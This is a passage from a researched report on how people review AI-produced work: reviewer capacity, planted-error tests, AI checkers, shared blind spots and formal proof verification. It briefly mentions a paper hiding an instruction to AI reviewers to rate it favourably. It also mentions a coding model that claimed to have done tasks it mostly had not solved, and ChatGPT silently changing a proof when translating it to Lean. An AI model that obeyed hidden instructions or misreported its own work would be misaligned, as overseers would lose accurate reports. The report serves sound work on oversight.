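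The company did not reach its target until the tenth month. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The table shows how review changed.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
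| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Review by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

By these shares, 61 of every 100 pull requests received no written comment from a human reviewer before volume grew. By the end, there were 310 pull requests for every original 100, and about 245 of those 310 received none. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for close review and to have handled most of the extra load by approving without comment. This doesn't prove neglect, because a reviewer may read a change carefully and find nothing to add.

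The company's usual measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that engineers merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, also fell slightly. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If reviewers had let through a lot of code that immediately broke the product, engineers would probably have reverted much more of it.

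Neither measure shows how many errors the reviewers caught. The merge rate would also be high if they approved everything. Reverts count only errors that somebody noticed and chose to undo instead of repairing. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 changes contain a serious error, that engineers later undo a tenth of those that get through, and that they undo another 10 changes for unrelated reasons. If reviewers went from catching 80 percent of the errors to catching 40 percent, the number getting through would triple from 4 to 12, but reverts would rise only from 10.4 to 11.2 per 1,000, an increase few companies would notice.

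Other results from the company are mixed. Bug fixes per developer rose by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for pull requests in general, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the bugs were old or came from new AI-written code. Pull requests that the company attributed to AI received about 9 percent more human comments than others of similar size by the same author, and took about 20 percent longer from first human review to merging, so reviewers were evidently still engaging with some of them. The AI reviewers may also have caught errors that people no longer looked for. The flat rates are therefore compatible with a fall in what the human reviewers caught.

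Other organisations also have less human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. When a pull request showed no sign of AI use, someone other than its author formally reviewed it about 80 percent of the time. For developers who run fleets of AI agents, the figure fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. In projects that stayed active throughout, it fell only to 40 percent, so part of the decline reflects a change in which projects were counted.

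### What high approval rates mean

AI agents often ask a person for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic said in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of these requests. The company worried that people who receive so many requests stop reading them. That concern is reasonable, but the approval rate alone does not confirm it.

In the example, a perfect reviewer would approve 98 percent of the items, since only 2 percent contain errors. A reviewer who caught 14 percent of the errors would approve 99.7 percent, and one who read nothing would approve all of them, two percentage points more than the perfect reviewer. Judging whether 93 percent is too high requires knowing how many of the requests a careful user would have refused.

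Errors found after approval are better evidence. Scientific journals and conferences rely on referees to check papers, and invented references should be among the easiest errors to find. Yet referees had passed all the conference papers that Naito mentions as probably containing invented references, which made up about one in twenty of those accepted. He also cites an estimate that AI tools wrote 21 percent of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, so some referees may have read little of the papers themselves.

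*To Err Is Human* (2025) searched for mistakes in 60 randomly chosen published AI papers. An AI tool flagged 316 possible mistakes. Human researchers confirmed 263 of them, an average of more than four per paper, and considered 86 of those substantive. Referees do not usually recalculate every formula, so they may not have been responsible for finding all of these mistakes.

Such counts show that referees miss errors, but not what share they miss. Calculating that share would also require counting the mistakes referees caught, including those in papers they rejected. A deployer can't calculate it for its own reviewer either, because it can count the errors she found but not the ones she missed.

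### Planting errors

A deployer can get around this by planting errors in some items, mixing those items into the queue unmarked, and counting how many the reviewer finds. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by projecting images of weapons onto X-ray scans of real bags.

If the reviewer finds 28 of 40 planted errors, her estimated detection rate is 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 55 to 82 percent. The deployer can use this rate to correct its other error counts. If she found six real errors in 375 checked items, the items probably contained eight or nine, which is an error rate of about 2.3 percent instead of 1.6.

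A deployer could instead have an expert recheck a sample of approved items, but the sample would have to be very large. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example in which 100 ordinary items contain only two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Planting errors gives the deployer enough defects to measure the rate.

The main weakness of the method is that planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers, and acknowledges that nobody knows how closely these resemble real errors. The seven that no system found were all omissions. A deployer that planted only wrong numbers, which are easy to create, could therefore overestimate how well its reviewers catch omissions. It should report a separate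 catch rate for each kind of error it plants, and should not apply those rates to other kinds.

Planting errors also makes errors more common. Adding 40 to a queue of 400 would raise the share of items with errors from 2 percent to about 11 percent. If people find errors more easily when errors are more common, the reviewer would do better during the test than on an ordinary day. Adding two a day would hardly change her work, but collecting 40 would take a month. The DiagnosUs results suggest that a deployer might permanently plant many errors to keep detection high, although reviewing each planted item takes time that could have gone to a real one.

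Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted errors, or slow down when they suspect one. The deployer has to remove every planted error before the item takes effect, because a false dose that reached a pharmacy would be far worse than having no measurement. The deployer should also count false alarms along with misses, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

### Which results would favour which limit

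The case for reducing the volume is strongest if detection falls steeply as reviewers get less time for each item, or as they tire. The patent study suggests that it does. According to The Hamilton Project's (2023) summary, the reforms that Frakes and Wasserman later proposed include more hours for examiners, especially senior ones, and a limit on repeat applications. There would be much less reason to limit the volume if reviewers found nearly as many errors in one minute as in six.

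Ranking items by stakes works only if reviewers can find dangerous errors when they have enough time, and if someone knows where those errors are likely to be. Some software projects already seem to rank changes. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that in open-source projects that merge some changes unreviewed, 69 percent of AI agents' changes to tests were merged without review, compared with 25 percent of their bug fixes. This suggests that developers skip reviewing changes they consider safe, but it doesn't show that they are right about which changes are safe. Ranking is more attractive if the high-stakes items also contain more errors, because reviewers would then see errors often enough to stay alert to them.

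The case for random sampling would be stronger if full checks were reliable and skims were poor. If a skim catches less than 14 percent of errors, the reviewer finds more by checking 70 items properly than by skimming. If a skim catches more, a random sample is still useful for measuring the error rate, but she should spend much of her day on the other items.

The case for moving the duty to the organisation is stronger if careful, unhurried reviewers still miss most errors, as the physicians in Biro's study did, because asking them to try harder would then achieve little. It is also stronger if the detection rate depends mainly on conditions the deployer controls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, all of which a deployer can influence.

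A deployer could test these possibilities by randomly assigning reviewers to queues of 70 or 400 items for a few weeks and planting the same errors in both. If reviewers caught 80 percent of the errors in the short queue but 5 percent in the long one, the deployer should shorten the queue or, if it cannot, have reviewers fully check a selection of items. If they caught 30 percent in the long queue, a reviewer who skimmed all 400 items would find 2.4 of the day's eight errors, more than twice as many as by fully checking 70 at random. But 5.6 errors would still get through, which may be too many if the items are dosing instructions.

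## Whether AI tools can do part of the checking

A second AI system could go through all 400 items long before the reviewer finished her 70. If it found most of the errors, she could spend her day correcting them instead of looking for them. People disagree about whether she may rely on it.

Those who disagree with Hila may point out that people constantly rely on things they can't inspect, as when a nurse trusts a thermometer or a doctor acts on a colleague's report. Reliabilism is the view that a belief can be justified because it comes from a reliable source. Hila contrasts it with reflective justification, which requires a person to understand why a claim is true, and fears that people who accept reliably correct AI output will stop trying to understand it. But Hila also holds that people who can't judge a claim have a duty to evaluate its source, which leaves room for a checker of known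 reliability.

Naito replies that an AI checker needs verifying too. He argues that when a person is accountable, approval based on an unverified checker "certifies what has not been reviewed". Having another AI system verify the checker only lengthens the chain, which ends with a human reviewer who has limited time. He thinks a thermometer is less of a problem because its reader knows that the number is a temperature and can compare it with a standard.

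This argument is weaker than it looks, because people can verify a checker without verifying each of its verdicts. A deployer can measure the checker's error rate on a sample of items that people have fully checked, and the sample need not grow with the number of items awaiting review. Knowing whether that rate will hold for new items is harder. How much this uncertainty matters depends on whether the checker sends doubtful items to a person, finds likely errors for a person to confirm, or replaces the human check.

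### Sending doubtful items to a person

A routing tool scores every item, and people either check only the items it flags or check those more thoroughly than the others. Reviewers still have to check the flagged items in full, and someone has to check a sample of the unflagged ones to find out what the tool misses.

In Yorke's test of one model on one task, a rule that flagged labels with lower confidence scores would have missed many errors. Her main version flagged 36 percent of the labels, and the rest were 83.6 percent accurate, compared with 69.6 percent for all labels. These figures imply that the flagged labels contained about 65 percent of the errors, nearly twice the share in a random selection of that size, and that the other 35 percent would have gone unreviewed. In the version that flagged only 0.9 percent, the unflagged labels were hardly more accurate than the whole set (68.7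 against 68.5 percent), so reviewing the flagged labels would have caught very few of the errors. Yorke did not test what human reviewers would have done with the flagged labels.

The best evidence for routing comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also helped radiologists detect suspicious findings.

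*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 percent of examinations went to a single reader. Examinations therefore averaged 1.1 readings instead of 2. This 45 percent cut is close to the 44.2 percent fall in workload that *Augmentation or erosion?* reports. The table combines its figures for cancers found with the final results from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

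| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The trial aimed to rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20 percent. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial met that aim but did not show that interval cancers fell. None of its analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm).

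These results are impressive, but a reviewer of AI drafts can't assume the same benefit. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the system replaced only second readings. The trial also can't separate the effect of routing from the effect of help with detection. And the mammograms came from an X-ray machine, whereas an AI checker might share blind spots with the AI that wrote a draft.

Suppose a routing tool picks 70 of the reviewer's 400 items, and those 70 contain six of the eight errors. She would find 4.8 errors on average, compared with 1.12 in a random 70, but the two errors in the other 330 items would go out. She could move ten of her daily checks to randomly chosen unflagged items. To show that fewer than 1 percent of unflagged items contain an error, she would need 375 checks that find no errors, which would take seven and a half weeks.

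### Finding errors for a person to confirm

An error-finding tool flags particular claims, and a reviewer has to check whether each one is wrong. The reviewer also can't assume an item is correct just because the tool flagged nothing in it.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a careful version of this, used in a Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result, so the AI could not cause automation bias in their initial readings. If the AI score was high enough, the examination went to a conference of radiologists even when neither reader had selected it. This arrangement did better than conventional reading.

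The rate of false alarms determines whether such a tool saves time. If it catches 90 percent of the eight errors and wrongly flags 5 percent of the 392 correct items, it flags about 27 items a day, which take the reviewer 161 minutes to check. If it wrongly flags 16 percent of the correct items, checking the flagged items takes her whole day.

Current AI graders would often exceed that, at least on hard tasks. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six language models could tell if formal mathematical statements matched the informal claims they were meant to express. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was right in 82.7 percent of 197 cases. Its scores imply that it missed 18 of the 110 mismatches and wrongly rejected 16 of the 87 matches. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, had proposed the reference answers, and a person decided only the cases it was unsure about. If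 the two models make similar mistakes, Sol's true accuracy is lower.

The rate at which a grader agrees with a person can exaggerate the grader's ability even more, since two graders that approved everything would agree completely. In an example from Jarmak, a grader and a person both approve 85 of 100 items, both reject 5, and disagree about the other 10, with each rejecting 5 that the other approves. They agree 90 percent of the time, but the grader catches only half of the ten defects the person found. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

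The use of AI code review has grown faster than the evidence on how well it works. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI tools came to review most pull requests, but the study does not show how many defects they caught. Running the code can give better evidence than another model's review. In tests that Jarmak describes, one coding model submitted work in every trial, but an external check found that it had solved the task in only 44 percent of them.

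### Errors that the generator and the checker share

If a checker misses 10 percent of errors, and its misses are unrelated to how the generator went wrong, it will miss an average of 0.8 errors on a day with eight. A second independent checker would reduce that to 0.08. But if four of the eight errors come from a blind spot that the generator and every checker share, such as misreading the same abbreviation, each checker will miss all four and 10 percent of the others.

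| Number of checkers | Errors left if misses are independent | Errors left if half lie in a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 4.04 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 4.004 |

Extra checkers hardly help when they all miss the same errors. A test with planted errors could also fail to reveal the problem, because a checker would catch 90 percent of the planted errors if none involved the abbreviation.

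Yorke's results suggest that such overlap can be large. For 191 of 1,199 questions, all eight versions of her setup gave the same label, which differed from the human coding. These 191 are about half of the main version's errors. The human coders may have been wrong about some of them, and all eight versions used the same model. But a deployer that released every item on which the versions agreed would have released all 191.

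*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a similar failure. GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof, OpenAI's Codex reviewed it, and a separate checking system called OSVerify found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing, but OSVerify found another error that broke the proof. The paper also says that in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, OSVerify found a mistake that the company's internal review had missed, although the main conclusions survived. These examples are all successes for OSVerify, so they do not show how often it misses errors.

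People and AI systems can also miss the same things. In the comparison of mammography software versions, the newer version gave its highest score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, but to 44.5 percent of interval cancers. Part of this gap may exist because some interval cancers were not visible at screening. The 44.5 percent figure is also encouraging, because it means the software gave its highest score to many cancers that the radiologists had not found.

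### Letting a tool replace the human check

If nobody looks at an item, people have to verify the tool instead. The ScreenTrustCAD trial provides some evidence that this can work. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, an AI system and one radiologist together found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and the AI system alone found 0.98 times as many. Both results met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial with 900 diabetic patients, in which an AI system screened for eye disease without a specialist's review. It detected 87.2 percent of cases and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of people without the disease.

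In these trials, the system looked for a known kind of finding, and researchers could determine the correct answer. A summary of a consultation can be wrong in many more ways. Replacing human checkers with AI also makes them less able to step in when needed if they lose practice. In one before-and-after study, doctors working without AI found a precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4 percent afterward. The study design cannot establish that AI use caused the decline.

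Submitters may also try to manipulate an AI checker. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that a paper had an instruction hidden in a figure telling AI reviewers to judge it favourably. The publisher has retracted the paper.

Even a good checker may not reduce total harm if it encourages a deployer to release more. Naito gives the example of a review agency where better screening halves the error rate but applications triple, so harmful approvals rise by 50%.

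### What a machine-checked proof leaves to people

Human checking is easiest to replace in formal proof. In the programming language Lean, an author writes a theorem and its proof so precisely that a computer can verify every step. But Lean verifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so a person still has to check that this statement matches the author's claim.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. They covered 372 families of related results, and the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many, but not all, of the manuscripts had Lean proofs. Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because one had a sign error and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more.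 According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that about half of the results were released without full verification.

A manuscript with a Lean proof can still claim too much. Qiu and colleagues mention one whose theorem applies only to two-dimensional objects of a certain kind. The formal version omits that condition, as OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation.

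The written argument may also differ from the one that Lean checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. When they asked for a Lean version of this argument, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. Lean therefore confirmed that the theorem was true but did not check the written proof.

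Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One bound in the paper requires control of four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The corresponding Lean code requires five, so it proves a weaker result. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound by a different argument. They do not claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

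The part that people still have to check can be much smaller than the proof. For a theorem about Brownian motion, the formal statement and its proof depend on 227 definitions and results. Qiu and colleagues report that a tool called Lean Compass selected 14 of these for people to compare with the intended meaning. AI systems can help with this comparison too. The auditing instructions in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) tell a model to look for subtle mismatches and for an easy proof or disproof, because a hard theorem that becomes easy once formalised has probably been mistranslated.

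Knowing that a theorem is true is also different from understanding why. In *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians told NPR that they believed the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. Reading the Lean code may not help much. In *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), Aryal found that 40 percent of OpenAI's formal proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13 percent in Lean's main library. This lack of understanding is a loss for mathematics, and the one Hila fears, but it would not make a theorem unsafe to rely on.

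Few items in a reviewer's queue have a formal statement to prove, but a simple program can still check parts of them. For example, it could compare every dose in a medical summary with the prescription in the patient's record. A person would still have to judge whether the prescription suits the patient and whether the summary leaves out a symptom.

### Evidence beside each claim

An interface can speed up the reviewer's own check by showing the source of each claim next to it. If this shortens a check from six minutes to two and she still finds 80 percent of the errors, she can check 210 items a day instead of 70 and find 3.36 errors instead of 1.12. The deployer would have to measure whether her detection rate stays the same at that speed.

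Source evidence, unlike an explanation the AI system writes, gives the reviewer something independent to check against, such as a prescription to compare with the dose. Naito notes that explanations have often failed to reduce automation bias, perhaps because a fluent explanation can be as wrong as the claim it supports. Jarmak adds that a reviewer can seem ineffective only because the interface hid the evidence she needed.

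In the Navier–Stokes dispute, Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT about a lemma they already doubted. Its answer gave the equation, the page of the paper and the lines of code that disagreed, so they could trace the discrepancy through the code themselves instead of trusting the answer.

Showing sources has two main weaknesses. The system may display the wrong passage, such as an old prescription, and the reviewer may not look further. It also cannot display a source for something the summary left out. To reveal omissions, the interface would have to start from the patient's record, list each medicine and allergy, and show where the summary mentions it, with a blank if it doesn't.

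### A test that would justify relying on a checker

A deployer should test a checker on its own AI system's outputs, because good results elsewhere may not carry over. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a sepsis model, already in use at hospitals, that scored 0.63 in an independent test, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. People should decide which test items contain errors before they see the checker's results, and the deployer should report misses and false alarms separately for each kind of error.

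The number of errors in the test matters more than the number of items. If a checker catches all of 29 real errors, the deployer can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 10 percent of such errors, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5 percent. If it misses one, the deployer needs a test with 46 errors to reach the same conclusion. If 2 percent of items contain errors and a reviewer finds 80 percent of them, she needs about 1,800 full checks, or 26 working days, to collect 29. Errors that both she and the checker miss are not counted, so a second person should independently check at least some of the same items.

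The deployer should also run the checker several times on the same items. When Yorke ran her main version five times without changing anything, 5.4 percent of the questions received a different label at least once. The deployer should test again whenever there is a new version of the checker or of the system it checks, since either could change which errors get through.

The acceptable miss rate depends on the stakes and on what would happen without the checker. MASAI compared the whole arrangement, including the radiologists, with existing practice, and counted the cancers that emerged later. A deployer could similarly assign items at random to its usual review or to review with the checker, then have people recheck a sample from both groups without knowing which group each item came from. If fewer serious errors got through with the checker, the reviewer would have good reason to rely on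 it for the kinds of error in the test.
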